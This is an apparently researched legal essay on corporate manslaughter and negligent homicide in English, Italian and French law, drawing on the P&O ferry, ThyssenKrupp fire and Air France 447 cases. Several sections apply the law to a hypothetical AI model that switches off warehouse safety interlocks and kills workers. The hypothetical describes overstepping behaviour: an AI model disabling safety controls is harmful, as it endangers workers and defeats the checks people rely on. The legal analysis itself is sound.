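In 1989 prosecutors charged the company and seven people, from the assistant bosun up to Develin, with manslaughter. The company's lawyers first argued that a company could not commit manslaughter, because the old legal writers had defined homicide as the killing of one human being by another. Mr Justice Turner rejected the argument and held that a court could try a company for manslaughter if someone who acted as its controlling mind had done what the offence requires.

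That ruling has lasted, but in October 1990, a few weeks after the trial opened, Turner directed the jury to acquit the company and five of the seven individual defendants. The prosecution then dropped its case against the other two, the assistant bosun and the chief officer.

Roper (2022) describes the case as a high-profile attempt to use gross negligence manslaughter. Strictly speaking, courts in 1990 still defined this kind of manslaughter through *Caldwell* recklessness, so the question was whether the risk had been obvious and serious. Turner found no evidence that a reasonably prudent person in the managers' posts would have recognised an obvious and serious risk. Under the directing-mind rule, this finding also cleared the company.

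Turner would not let the prosecution add the defendants' failings together. The captains of the Pride knew that ships had sailed with open doors, but they did not run the company. The managers who joked about the lights had read the captains' request, but none of them had designed the whole reporting system. The captain of the Herald relied on that system without knowing how often it had failed. The directors could have changed it but had not taken enough interest to find out about its failures. Together, these failings look like those of a company that had been warned and did nothing, but the law then required each person's conduct to be judged separately, which left a series of smaller lapses. The rule protected big companies most, because their knowledge is likely to be divided among more people.

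A small firm had no such protection. In March 1993 four teenagers died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, organised by an activity centre whose managing director, Peter Kite, ran it closely. Two instructors had resigned and warned him in writing that somebody's child might not come home. Because Kite had all the relevant knowledge himself, a jury could convict both him and his company, OLL Ltd, in 1994. OLL was the first company in England to be found guilty of manslaughter.

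### The elements of the 2007 Act

The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, in force since 6 April 2008, created an offence that only organisations can commit, called corporate homicide in Scotland. An organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a relevant duty of care to the person who died. Its senior management must have contributed a substantial element of the breach. According to the Act's Explanatory Notes, liability no longer depends on the guilt of one or more individuals.

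Like gross negligence manslaughter by an individual, corporate manslaughter does not require awareness of the risk. Foresight still matters as evidence, because ignoring a known danger is much worse than failing to notice it.

Suppose that the warehouse from the first example is in Birmingham, the developer is in California, and the worker who died was employed by the developer's customer. The judge would first have to decide whether the developer owed the worker a duty of care under the law of negligence. The Act covers duties connected with supplying goods or services, "whether for consideration or not", so a free chatbot or a model that anyone can download could qualify. Since 1932, manufacturers have owed a duty of care under English law to people whom their products could foreseeably injure, and a judge could fairly easily extend that duty to the developer of a model sold for running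 machinery. This would be harder if the customer had used a general-purpose model for a purpose that the developer had forbidden. Under the Act, the judge must also disregard any rule that denies a duty to people who accepted a risk, which limits the protection a developer could get from its terms of service.

P&O's managers would have met the requirement about senior management, and a developer's are likely to meet it too. Senior management means the people who play significant roles in deciding how to run the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in actually running it. A frontier developer's main product is its latest model, so the people who approve its release almost certainly fit. The jury may also consider their failings together, which Turner could not do. If the testers' note about the safety interlock stopped at a middle manager, the executives' ignorance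 is no longer a complete defence, because the prosecution can argue that they were responsible for a release process that let such notes stop there. The defence has a better case if the executives had set up a sound process and one manager hid the note from them.

A breach is gross if the conduct falls "far below what can reasonably be expected of the organisation in the circumstances". Under section 8, the jury must consider whether the organisation broke any health and safety legislation relating to the breach and, if so, how serious that failure was and how great a risk of death it posed. The jury may also consider attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices that were likely to have encouraged or tolerated such a failure. The ferry managers' comments on the indicator lights are evidence of this kind, as would be a message in a developer's internal chat mocking the testers for worrying.

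Section 8 fits an AI developer less well than a ferry operator or a builder. Builders have detailed safety rules for scaffolding and trenches, and a jury can compare what a firm did with what the rules required. If a developer released a model with a measured rate of misbehaviour, a prosecutor would probably have to rely on the general duty in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect the public from the risks of their work so far as is reasonably practicable. Official guidance counts under section 8 only if it comes from a body that enforces health and safety law, which excludes the AI Security Institute, the British government's research body for testing models. But the jury may consider anything else it finds relevant, so if a developer had published its own conditions for releasing a model and then ignored them, the jury could compare the release with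 those conditions.

Causation is probably the weakest part of a case against a developer. The management failure need not be the only cause of death, so the bosun's being asleep would not have given P&O a defence. In the warehouse, the developer would blame the customer for connecting a conveyor to the model without a separate physical cut-off. A customer's carelessness does not usually break the chain of causation in English law, but another adult's free, deliberate and informed decision can, as the House of Lords held in *R v Kennedy* (2007), where a man had injected himself with heroin that the defendant had supplied. The prosecution is therefore more likely to fail on causation if a user chose to hurt himself or somebody else. Prosecutors would also need records of the session to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the model switched off the interlock that morning, because showing that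 it had done so in tests would not be enough on its own.

The Act can apply to the developer even though it is based in California. It covers any body corporate "wherever incorporated", and section 28 requires the fatal harm to have occurred in the United Kingdom, its territorial waters or one of a few other places, including British-registered ships. The Act would therefore have covered the Herald even though it capsized off Belgium. The managers' decisions can have been made anywhere. Prosecutors would still have to obtain evidence from abroad, and a fine would be easier to collect from a company with assets in Britain. They would also have to choose the right defendant within a corporate group, since a British subsidiary that sells access to a model may have had no say in its release.

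The Director of Public Prosecutions must consent before anyone can start a case in England and Wales, so bereaved families cannot bring one on their own. The main penalty is an unlimited fine. The court can also order the company to correct the failings behind the death, or to publicise its conviction. For a developer, an order to change its testing process, or to withdraw a faulty model until it had done so, might well cost more than the fine.

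### Small firms, a sports body and Grenfell Tower

In February 2011, Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings became the first company convicted under the Act. Alexander Wright, a 27-year-old geologist it employed, had died in September 2008 when a deep, unsupported trial pit collapsed on him at a site in Gloucestershire. The company, which had about eight employees, had sent him into the pit although industry guidance forbade entering unsupported pits deeper than 1.2 metres. It was fined £385,000, more than its annual turnover. The Court of Appeal upheld the fine, accepting that it might put the company out of business.

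Prosecutors could probably have convicted such a small company under the old law. The same is true of many of the few dozen organisations convicted since, most of them small or medium-sized. The case of CAV Aerospace, a manufacturer convicted in 2015, shows more clearly what the Act added. A stack of metal had fallen on and killed a worker at a subsidiary's warehouse near Cambridge. Managers at the site had repeatedly warned CAV, the parent company, over several years that they were storing too much metal. The court fined CAV £600,000 for the death. The case should concern any AI company whose safety team keeps warning head office about the same fault.

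Judges have been less receptive to some other prosecutions. Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust was the first health trust charged under the Act, over the death of a woman after an emergency caesarean. In 2016 the trial judge directed the trust's acquittal.

The law firm Kingsley Napley's *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026) lists more recent cases. Greenfeeds, an animal feed maker, was fined £2 million in 2022 after two workers drowned in a tanker of pig feed. The judge found that the company had "simply ignored" repeated warnings, and a senior manager was sentenced to 13 years in prison for gross negligence manslaughter. Ward Recycling was fined £1.75 million in 2024 after a loading shovel hit and killed an agency worker. UK Athletics, the sport's governing body, later pleaded guilty over the 2017 death of a Paralympian. None of these defendants is nearly as large as a frontier developer.

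Kingsley Napley gives expected fines of £300,000 to £7.5 million, which are the starting points in the sentencing guideline. The guideline's full range is £180,000 to £20 million, and judges can go higher for a very large organisation. Even £20 million would be a small expense for a company with billions in revenue, so the conviction itself might do more damage.

The largest test of the Act may be the fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London where 72 people died on 14 June 2017. Police asked prosecutors on 30 September 2026 to consider charges including corporate manslaughter, according to The Star's *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026). Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people* reported that the files concern 20 companies and other organisations and 54 individuals. Prosecutors have promised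 decisions before the fire's tenth anniversary in June 2027, and nobody had been charged by early December 2026. An earlier public inquiry found that the deaths were avoidable, but that finding does not establish any crime.

Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026) reports that the organisations in the files include the housing ministry and the local council. The Act covers government departments but excludes duties arising from public policy decisions, which may protect the ministry but would not protect a private manufacturer. If prosecutors charge one of the larger companies, a jury will at last have to decide what "senior management" and "gross breach" mean in a business with many layers of management and several contractors. Its decision would be an especially useful precedent for a frontier AI developer's lawyers.

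### The senior-manager rule of 2026

Since 29 June 2026 prosecutors have had another way to hold companies responsible. Under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, an organisation is guilty of any offence that one of its senior managers commits while exercising authority that it has given them, or appears to have given them. The Act defines a senior manager much as the 2007 Act defines senior management. Section 250 replaces a 2023 rule that covered only economic crimes. Prosecutors had not brought any cases under that rule when Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) appeared in May.

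Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) predicts that courts will decide who counts as a senior manager by looking at a person's real influence over decisions rather than their job title, and suggests that heads of divisions and senior project managers could qualify. At a frontier developer, that could include the head of deployment and perhaps the head of safety. Unlike a company accused of failing to prevent fraud, the developer cannot defend itself by proving that it had good procedures.

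Lawyers disagree, at least implicitly, on whether the new rule applies to manslaughter. Section 20 of the 2007 Act abolished gross negligence manslaughter for companies, as the Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Manslaughter* guidance states, and the 2026 Act did not repeal section 20. Kingsley Napley nevertheless thinks a company can now be guilty of that offence through a guilty senior manager. The words "an offence" in section 250 are wide enough to support this. But Parliament had replaced the old offence with a specific one that has its own conditions, and would probably have mentioned bringing the old one back. The view that companies still cannot commit gross negligence manslaughter seems somewhat stronger, but no court has ruled on the question.

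Even on Kingsley Napley's reading, the case against P&O would have failed under section 250. Develin was senior enough to count as a senior manager, but Turner had found too little evidence to convict him. Section 250 widens the group of people whose guilt counts as the company's, but it still requires one of them to be guilty of the whole offence. Only the 2007 Act deals with knowledge that is spread among several people.

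The rule also does not cover the conduct of a model, which has no guilty mind to attribute. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, concludes that this gap calls for a new offence for developers. The gap exists for harm short of death, but after a death in Britain, prosecutors could already prosecute the developer over its precautions under the 2007 Act, without treating the model as anyone's agent.

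Section 250 may matter more to a developer before anybody dies. Under a 2022 statute on public nuisance, a person in England and Wales commits an offence if he intentionally or recklessly creates a risk of serious harm, including death or injury, to a section of the public. A head of deployment might commit this offence if he knew that a model sometimes disabled safety interlocks and unreasonably released it to warehouses across the country. If he did, the company would now be guilty too under section 250.

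If the manager had approved the release in San Francisco, the company would point to section 250's exception for conduct wholly outside the United Kingdom. The exception applies only if the company would have committed no offence by doing the same thing itself, and Osborne Clarke considers it narrower than it first appears. The developer could also use the defence of reasonable excuse to public nuisance, arguing that the model's benefits gave its manager such an excuse. Parliament created the offence mainly with disruptive protesters in mind, and using it to prosecute a software release would be new.

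## The ThyssenKrupp fire and the line between carelessness and intent

Unlike the prosecutors in the Ford and P&O cases, prosecutors in Turin claimed that a manager had intended people's deaths. He was a chief executive who had put off buying a fire-suppression system, and in 2011 a court convicted him of intentional homicide. Two higher courts later held that he had been negligent. All three courts accepted that he had foreseen a fatal fire, but they disagreed about his attitude to it.

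### Foreseeing a death and accepting it

Italian criminal law has no separate category of recklessness, so it must treat people whom an American court would call reckless as acting either with intent or with negligence. Someone who foresees a death as possible and accepts it acts with dolus eventualis and is guilty of intentional homicide. A person who foresees the death without accepting it acts with conscious negligence and is guilty of negligent homicide, with a heavier sentence for going ahead despite foreseeing the harm. Conscious negligence is traditionally described as trusting that the harm will not happen. The textbook example is a knife-thrower who knows he could hit his assistant but relies on his skill.

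Two earlier cases about drivers, reviewed in *Cassazione Penale, Sezioni Unite, 18 settembre 2014 n. 38343* (2014), show how the Corte di Cassazione, Italy's highest criminal court, distinguished carelessness from intent. In the first, a man upset after a quarrel with his girlfriend drove through a red light at high speed, killed a couple on a motorcycle, and said, "Oh God, I've killed them." The court thought his shock was hard to reconcile with having accepted their deaths, and treated the case as negligence. In the second, a man fleeing the police in a stolen two-tonne van drove through a series of red lights at more than 100 kilometres an hour, hit a car without braking, and then tried to run away. The court found good reason to think that he had accepted the possibility of a fatal crash in order to escape.

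Under the Model Penal Code, a court could convict both drivers of reckless manslaughter because both knew of the danger. Acceptance would matter only if the prosecution sought a murder conviction by proving extreme indifference to life. Filodiritto's *The Thyssen accident Court case* translates dolus eventualis as "recklessness", which is misleading because much of what common-law courts call recklessness is only conscious negligence in Italy. Germany's Federal Court of Justice also keeps intentional homicide narrow by emphasising the defendant's will, according to Dova (2015).

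### The fire on line 5

Line 5 of the ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin heat-treated steel strip and cleaned it in acid. Just after midnight on 6 December 2007, a badly aligned strip rubbed against the frame of the line for several minutes and threw off sparks that set fire to oil and oil-soaked paper. Workers tried to put out the flames with short-range extinguishers, as the emergency plan required, and with a fire hose that produced no water. The heat then burst a rubber pipe of high-pressure hydraulic oil. The oil sprayed out as a mist and caught fire, and the burning cloud spread 12 metres. Seven workers died of their burns.

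The steelworks belonged to the German group's Italian subsidiary, whose chief executive was Harald Espenhahn. The company was closing the Turin plant and moving its equipment to its main site at Terni. In June 2006 a fire destroyed one of the group's plants in Germany. It caused hundreds of millions of euros of damage and, only by luck, killed no one. The group then made fire prevention a priority and set aside an extra several million euros for the Italian subsidiary. Its technical working group and consultants for its insurer, Axa, recommended automatic systems to detect and put out fires. The subsidiary's managers budgeted €800,000 for a system on line 5, but Espenhahn postponed the spending, first to a later financial year and then until after the move to Terni.

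The company neglected cleaning, maintenance and training, although small fires broke out on the line daily. The plan to dismantle the line could explain why a manager would not want to fit an expensive system, but not why the company neglected these cheaper precautions. After the German fire, the company had given its workers in Terni long-range extinguishers, which the appeal judges believed would have saved the men in Turin. The company stated in its annual report that it had invested none of the special fire money in Turin because the plant was due to close. Health inspectors found 116 breaches there after the accident.

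### Three courts, two answers

On 15 April 2011 the Assize Court of Turin convicted Espenhahn of intentional homicide and sentenced him to 16 and a half years in prison. It convicted five other managers of negligent homicide, with sentences from 10 years and 10 months to 13 and a half years. The judges thought all six had hoped to avoid a disaster. They thought this hope was reasonable only for the five managers, who could count on Espenhahn to use his greater powers, while he had nobody else to count on.

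The appeal court disagreed on 28 February 2013. It held that intent required Espenhahn to have accepted the deaths themselves, not just the risk of them. The court thought he had believed, very mistakenly, that the workers would keep putting out small fires as they always had. It convicted him of negligent homicide instead and reduced his sentence to 10 years. The other five defendants received seven to nine years.

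The prosecutor appealed to the Corte di Cassazione. He argued that Espenhahn had no rational basis for hope, since the most skilled workers had left and the rest had poor equipment for fighting fires. He also objected to the appeal court's test of whether Espenhahn would have acted the same way had he been certain that people would die. Almost no employer would, he argued, so the test would rule out convictions for intentional homicide over workplace safety.

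The Joint Sections, an enlarged panel of the Corte di Cassazione that settles disputed points of law, ruled against him on 24 April 2014. They held that knowing of a danger and managing it badly is typical of negligence. If accepting a risk were enough to prove intent, a driver who knowingly ran a red light in heavy traffic would be guilty of intentional homicide whenever somebody died. The prosecution must prove that the defendant clearly pictured the particular harm as a real possibility, weighed it against what he wanted, and went ahead even if that meant causing it.

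The judges also corrected the traditional view that a consciously negligent person must have persuaded himself that all will be well. He may still be in doubt, or have only a vague idea of the harm, and through carelessness or poor judgement fail to act. Unresolved doubt is some evidence that he accepted the harm, but not proof. A manager with no good reason to be confident that harm will be avoided is therefore not automatically guilty of intentional homicide.

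### How a court infers acceptance

Judges cannot observe acceptance directly, so the Corte di Cassazione set out indicators from which they may infer it. The list is not exhaustive, and no single indicator is required.

| Indicator | How it bears on acceptance |
|---|---|
| The act itself | In violent crimes, the weapon, the number of blows and the part of the body attacked are important evidence. |
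| Distance from proper conduct | The more extreme the breach of safety rules, the more reason to consider intent. |
| Character and experience | A woman who infected her partner with HIV had already lost her husband to AIDS, so she understood the danger. A knife-thrower's long experience supports his confidence. |
| Duration and repetition | Long, considered conduct suggests acceptance, while a sudden impulse suggests negligence. |
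| Behaviour afterwards | Trying to escape suggests acceptance. Shock or prompt help suggests negligence. |
| Purpose | The harm must make sense as a price the defendant would pay for his aim. |
| Probability | A higher chance of harm suggests acceptance, but it must be judged as the defendant saw it. |
| Cost to the defendant | Someone whom the harm would also hurt is less likely to have accepted it. |
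| Setting | Harm caused during a crime suggests intent more strongly than harm caused during lawful activity. |
| Reasons for hope | Hope alone counts for little, but the reasons behind it can be revealing. |
| The certainty test | A person who would have acted even if sure of the harm has accepted it. |

Italian lawyers call the certainty test Frank's first formula, after the German jurist Reinhard Frank. A judge applying it to Espenhahn would ask whether Espenhahn would still have postponed the spending if he had known that seven workers would certainly die as a result. If the evidence showed that he would have, he had accepted their deaths. The Joint Sections considered this the most important indicator, and practically decisive when the evidence allows a reliable answer. But often it doesn't, and some defendants could not say what they would have done. Judges must therefore consider the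 other indicators too, and if a reasonable doubt remains, they must find negligence rather than intent.

The Joint Sections saw nothing to suggest that Espenhahn would have accepted such an outcome. The group was campaigning hard against fire, and they did not believe a senior executive would knowingly defy that campaign and accept another disaster like the one in Germany. They also noted that the Turin plant's director had it cleaned before Espenhahn's visits, which gave him a false picture of its condition.

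This was a generous reading. The campaign also gave Espenhahn clearer warnings than most executives receive, and the judges conceded that he had other information about the plant. But those warnings mainly proved foresight, which was no longer disputed. The prosecutor's worry about the certainty test was largely justified, even though the Joint Sections made that test only one indicator among several. An executive usually runs a lawful business that a disaster would badly damage, so several of the other indicators also tend to favour a finding of negligence.

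### The sentences and the company's fine

The courts also convicted all six men of a separate offence, deliberately failing to install safety equipment. The men had meant to leave out the fire system but had not meant anyone to die. The Joint Sections upheld the basic offence but removed the finding that the missing system had caused the disaster. *Si conclude definitivamente il processo ThyssenKrupp* (Aimi, 2017) quotes their reasoning that the company could not have finished the system before the middle of 2009, even if it had acted quickly.

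The homicide convictions survived because they also rested on other failings, such as the dirty floor and the poor extinguishers. Aimi argues that the homicide sentences should still have been shorter, since the missing system was perhaps the most important failing in the original case. A prosecutor of an AI developer would face a similar question of timing. A safeguard that needed two years of research could not have prevented a death six months after the developer decided to do without it, but a warning or a delayed release might have.

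The Joint Sections' written judgment, published in September 2014, barred any increase in the sentences, although the news agency ANSA (2014) had expected the ruling to lead to stiffer ones. A new appeal court set prison terms ranging from six years and eight months to nine years and eight months, and the Corte di Cassazione upheld them on 13 May 2016.

The courts fined the company €1 million and confiscated €800,000, the amount it had saved on the fire system. They also barred it from public subsidies and from advertising for six months. Under a 2001 decree, an Italian company can be liable for certain offences that its senior people commit in its interest or to its advantage, if it did not have a proper system for preventing them. The company objected that a fatal accident is in no company's interest. The Joint Sections replied that the test applies to the careless conduct, which had saved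 money and kept production going.

The company's prevention system was also inadequate. The board added negligent homicide to it only on 21 December 2007, about two weeks after the fire. Even then, the body meant to supervise the system included the manager responsible for safety, who would have been checking his own work. An AI developer would have the same problem if the people who approve a release also sat on the committee that reviews it. However, the decree covers negligent homicide only when it involves a breach of workplace safety rules, so it might apply more easily to a warehouse operator than to the developer of its software.

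### Two developers with the same test result

Suppose two developers each find that their model sometimes switches off a warehouse's safety interlock. Managers at both companies realise that this could kill a worker. The first developer builds a filter that blocks the model's commands to the interlock, pays outside experts to try to defeat it, and releases the model after they fail. The second releases its model without any safeguard, to keep up with a competitor. Each model later causes a death.

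An American court would treat both developers as aware of the danger. The first would probably not be reckless, even though its filter failed, because the court would consider the filter when deciding whether the remaining risk was substantial and unjustifiable. The second probably would be reckless, and the prosecution would not have to prove that its managers had accepted the death.

In Italy, the first developer's managers would be guilty of negligence at most, and perhaps of nothing if they had tested the filter properly. Under the Assize Court's 2011 reasoning, the second developer's managers would have been at greater risk of being found to have acted with intent, because they had no reasonable basis for hoping that the harm would not happen. Under the Joint Sections' ruling, they would most likely be guilty of conscious negligence.

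To convict the managers of intentional homicide, a prosecutor would need evidence that they had considered a worker's death and decided that the release was worth it. Minutes of such a discussion would be strong evidence, as would a forecast comparing the cost of compensating bereaved families with the expected revenue. Many people wrongly believe that Ford's rollover memo made this comparison. If the managers believed that a death was certain or highly probable, the prosecutor could allege direct intent, a more serious form of intent than dolus eventualis.

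If the first developer's managers learned from customers' records that commands were getting through their filter, and kept the model on sale, they could no longer say that they trusted the filter. They would then be in the same position as the second developer's managers, and the prosecutor would still have to prove acceptance. A chief executive who had seen only reassuring summaries would have a better defence, much as Espenhahn benefited from the cleaning before his visits.

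The best evidence against either group might come after a first death. If managers knew that their model had caused a worker's death in this way and could easily have withdrawn it, but left it running unchanged, they would find it much harder to argue that they would have acted differently had they been certain of the harm.

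## Air France flight 447 and the weight of earlier incidents

A company can learn of a danger from incidents that hurt nobody. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 after a sensor failure, killing all 228 people on board. Pilots had already reported a series of similar failures to Air France, and airlines had reported them to Airbus, which built the aircraft. A Paris court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter in 2023, and an appeal court convicted them in 2026. Both courts found that the companies had been careless, but they disagreed about whether the carelessness had caused the deaths. The prosecutors in the Boeing case had avoided that question by charging fraud.

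### Four minutes over the Atlantic

The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, at night and near storm clouds. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Airliners measure their speed with Pitot probes, which are small forward-facing tubes. At 2:10 a.m. GMT, ice crystals probably blocked the aircraft's probes, according to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. The speed readings became incorrect, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without their usual protection against stalling.

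A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but the copilot at the controls raised it. The aircraft climbed steeply, slowed down and stalled. A warning sounded, but neither copilot recognised the stall. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and he could not work out what was wrong either. By then the stall warning was cutting in and out, because the computers kept rejecting the extreme sensor readings. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the speed readings failed.

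Two of the BEA's findings favoured the companies. The ice on the copilot's probe had cleared within 45 seconds. A simulation of the first minute indicated that if the copilot had left the controls alone, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left but stayed close to its altitude. The companies could therefore argue that the pilots had crashed an aircraft that could still fly.

### The earlier sensor failures

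Iced probes were a problem long before flight 447. In 2001 the French authorities ordered airlines to replace an earlier model on the A330, and Air France's aircraft came with a newer one made by Thales. In November 2003 at least two probes iced up on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM. Both pilots pulled the nose up and set off the stall warning, much as the copilot of flight 447 later did, but they then pushed the nose down hard and kept control.

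Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines told Airbus of 16 incidents in which water or ice may have blocked at least two probes. Nine happened in 2008 and three in early 2009. The stall warning sounded in six of the 16. After the crash, Airbus counted 32 such events going back to 2003, but according to an earlier BEA report, it learned of 12 of them only after flight 447 was lost. A court assessing the company's foresight has to leave those 12 out.

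Air France pilots filed nine reports between May 2008 and March 2009, three of them in August 2008. Seven mentioned stall warnings, and two captains added that the failure could unsettle a crew. When the airline searched its flight data after the crash, it found six more incidents from 2008.

In September 2008, Air France asked Airbus whether a newer Thales probe would help. Airbus replied that it probably would not, and that nothing could remove the risk of icing completely. Thales tested both models in February 2009 and found that the newer one performed better in ice. Airbus passed on the results on 15 April, and Air France decided to replace the probes on all its long-haul Airbus aircraft. The first batch arrived on 26 May, six days before flight 447 crashed with the old probes still fitted.

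Regulators learned of the problem slowly. Airbus graded the failure as "major", the second-lowest of four levels, so it did not have to notify the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA heard of no further cases on these aircraft from late 2005 until September 2008, when French officials forwarded a letter from the head of Air Caraïbes, a small airline that had had two. In December Airbus told EASA that it could not explain the sharp rise in incidents that year, but that the aircraft were still airworthy. That month, at a training symposium in Paris, Airbus listed frozen probes among the problems that could lead to a stall. In March 2009 EASA accepted the grade of "major" and decided not to make airlines change their probes.

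The symposium is the clearest evidence that Airbus foresaw the kind of accident that followed, although Airbus also used it to warn its customers. EASA's decision helps Airbus because a specialist regulator had reviewed the incidents and thought the risk tolerable. But EASA did that review with Airbus, so its view was not fully independent.

### What the pilots had practised

In assigning its grade, Airbus assumed that airlines would train their crews to deal with unreliable speed readings. The company described the problem in its manuals and gave about ten presentations on it between 1998 and 2008. All three pilots of flight 447 had practised for it in a simulator during the 15 months before the crash. But the Air France exercise was set shortly after take-off and involved no alarms or surprise. The two copilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, in their basic training and when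 they first qualified on a smaller Airbus.

After the crash the BEA studied 13 earlier incidents in detail. It found no sign that any crew had carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four crews had not identified the problem, yet all 13 aircraft had stayed within their safe limits. In a wider comparison of 17 incidents, many crews had doubted the stall warning.

The defence could argue that pilots with the same equipment had coped every time. The prosecution could reply that they had coped without using the procedure that Airbus's grade depended on. The prosecution's argument seems more persuasive, because the incidents showed that an important safeguard was not working, even though no one had yet died.

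The companies foresaw the sensor failures and the stall warnings, but it is less clear that they knew in time that crews were not using the procedure. This was foreseeable, since a careful study of past incidents would have revealed it, but the investigators did their study only after the crash. If French law had required recklessness, the difference between what the companies foresaw and what was only foreseeable might have decided the case.

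### Negligence and a certain cause

Article 221-6 of the French Penal Code makes it an offence to cause a death through clumsiness, imprudence, inattention, negligence or a breach of a legal duty of care. An individual faces up to three years in prison and a fine of €45,000, according to the handbook *Les infractions en droit pénal spécial*. The maximum fine for a company is €225,000, five times as high. The prosecution does not have to prove that anyone knew of the risk.

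Article 121-3, reproduced in IEN Hazebrouck's *Code pénal article 121-3* (2017), protects individuals who caused a death only indirectly, by helping to create the dangerous situation or failing to prevent the harm. They are guilty only if they deliberately broke a specific safety rule, or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a particularly grave risk they could not have been unaware of. Companies do not have this protection, so a French court can convict a company of ordinary negligence even when none of its managers is guilty of a crime. The English judge in the P&O case could not do this. Prosecutors must still show that one of the company's governing bodies or representatives committed the fault while acting on its behalf.

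A criminal conviction requires a certain link between the fault and the death, though the link may be indirect. If better training would have given the passengers of flight 447 a 60 percent chance of survival, a civil court could compensate their families for the lost chance, but a criminal court would have to acquit.

### The acquittal of 2023

The case nearly ended without a trial. Investigating judges dismissed it in 2019, and the appeal court revived it in 2021 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). At the first trial, even the prosecutors asked for an acquittal.

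On 17 April 2023 the Paris criminal court listed four acts of negligence by Airbus. They included keeping probes in service that seemed to freeze more often than others, and withholding information from airlines, according to Firstpost's *France*. The court also criticised how Air France had passed a note about the probes to its pilots. Firstpost counts two faults by the airline, whereas Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023) counts one. Judge Sylvie Daunis said that no definite link between these failings and the crash had been established, and the court acquitted both companies.

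The evidence about the probes made certainty hard to reach. Of the 32 incidents Airbus had counted, 26 involved the model on flight 447, but two involved the newer Thales probe and one involved a probe from another manufacturer. If Air France had changed the probes earlier, the new ones might also have frozen that night.

### The conviction of 2026

Prosecutors had asked for the acquittal, but they appealed against it ten days later. They said they wanted the appeals process to run its full course, as Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) reported. By the end of the second trial, in autumn 2025, they were asking for convictions and the maximum fine. On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus and imposed the maximum fine. In a summary of its reasons, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the court identified six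 faults and held that each had contributed to the deaths in an "indirect but certain" way.

| Company | Fault | Link to the crash, according to the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | No cockpit message explaining the failure in its first seconds | A message would have allowed the crew to react properly. |
| Airbus | No stall recovery procedure before the crash | A procedure would have allowed the crew to react properly, and experts thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. |
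| Airbus | Grading the failure as "major" instead of "hazardous" | EASA lacked the basis for ordering better training or grounding the aircraft. |
| Airbus | Silence and delay in informing airlines | Airlines put off decisions about training. |
| Air France | Missing or unsuitable training for iced probes | The crew was not prepared for the situation it met. |
| Air France | Poor use of its pilots' reports from 2008 and 2009 | Pilots lacked information they needed to cope with the failure. |

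Most of the faults on this list concern how well the companies had prepared pilots for frozen probes. Unlike the first court's list, it does not include leaving the old probes in service. That probably made causation easier to prove, because the judges did not have to decide whether newer probes would have frozen too.

The defence argued that the pilots' mistakes were the only cause of the accident and had broken the chain of causation. The judges answered that the companies' faults ruled this argument out from the start, and that the evidence did not support it. They seem to have reasoned that if a company negligently leaves pilots unprepared for an emergency, its negligence does harm through their confused response. The pilots' mistakes are then a result of the company's fault and cannot excuse it.

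That is a sound answer to the claim that the pilots alone were to blame. But the court reportedly called the companies "solely and entirely responsible", which was more than it needed to say, since a contributing fault is enough for a conviction. The phrase is also hard to reconcile with the BEA investigators' account of the accident, in which five of the six listed events were actions or omissions of the crew. However, the BEA was not trying to assign blame and did not ask who should have trained the pilots better.

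The summary is weakest where it infers what the crew would have done from what would have allowed them to react properly. A stall recovery procedure may not help pilots who never realise that they have stalled. The missing cockpit message and the poor training are stronger grounds, because they affected whether the pilots could have recognised the problem.

### The companies' appeal

Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court. Airbus (2026) objected that the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' earlier submissions, but did not mention that the prosecutors had since changed their position. Air France said its criminal liability "had previously been ruled out twice", according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

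The Court of Cassation will decide whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly, without re-examining the facts. It can uphold the convictions, annul them or order another trial, as Airways explains. Alain Jakubowicz, a lawyer for the families, told Reuters that a third hearing of all the evidence was possible, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). No ruling had been reported by early December 2026, so the convictions are not final.

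The fines come to less than €1,000 per death for each company. Newsday (2026) reported that Nelson Faria Marinho, a Brazilian who lost his son, told reporters he wanted the executives of the time to go to prison, but only the companies had stood trial. In September 2026 the Paris criminal court imposed the same maximum fine on the airline Swiftair over a 2014 crash in the Sahel that killed 116 people, according to France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026).

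### Near misses in a warehouse

Suppose customers of the warehouse developer report 16 cases in which its model switched off a safety interlock. Each time, a worker stopped the conveyor before anyone got hurt. The developer grades the fault as moderate because its manual tells operators to watch an alarm panel and press the emergency stop.

These reports would be better evidence of foresight than the developer's own tests, which, like Thales's wind tunnel tests, cannot reproduce every real condition. Harmless incidents involving AI agents elsewhere could also put a developer on notice if the fault is similar enough.

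The reports might also show whether the safeguard works. If most of the workers had ignored the alarm panel and pulled out a plug, the developer would have reason to doubt that operators follow its manual, and could no longer safely base its grade on the assumption that they do.

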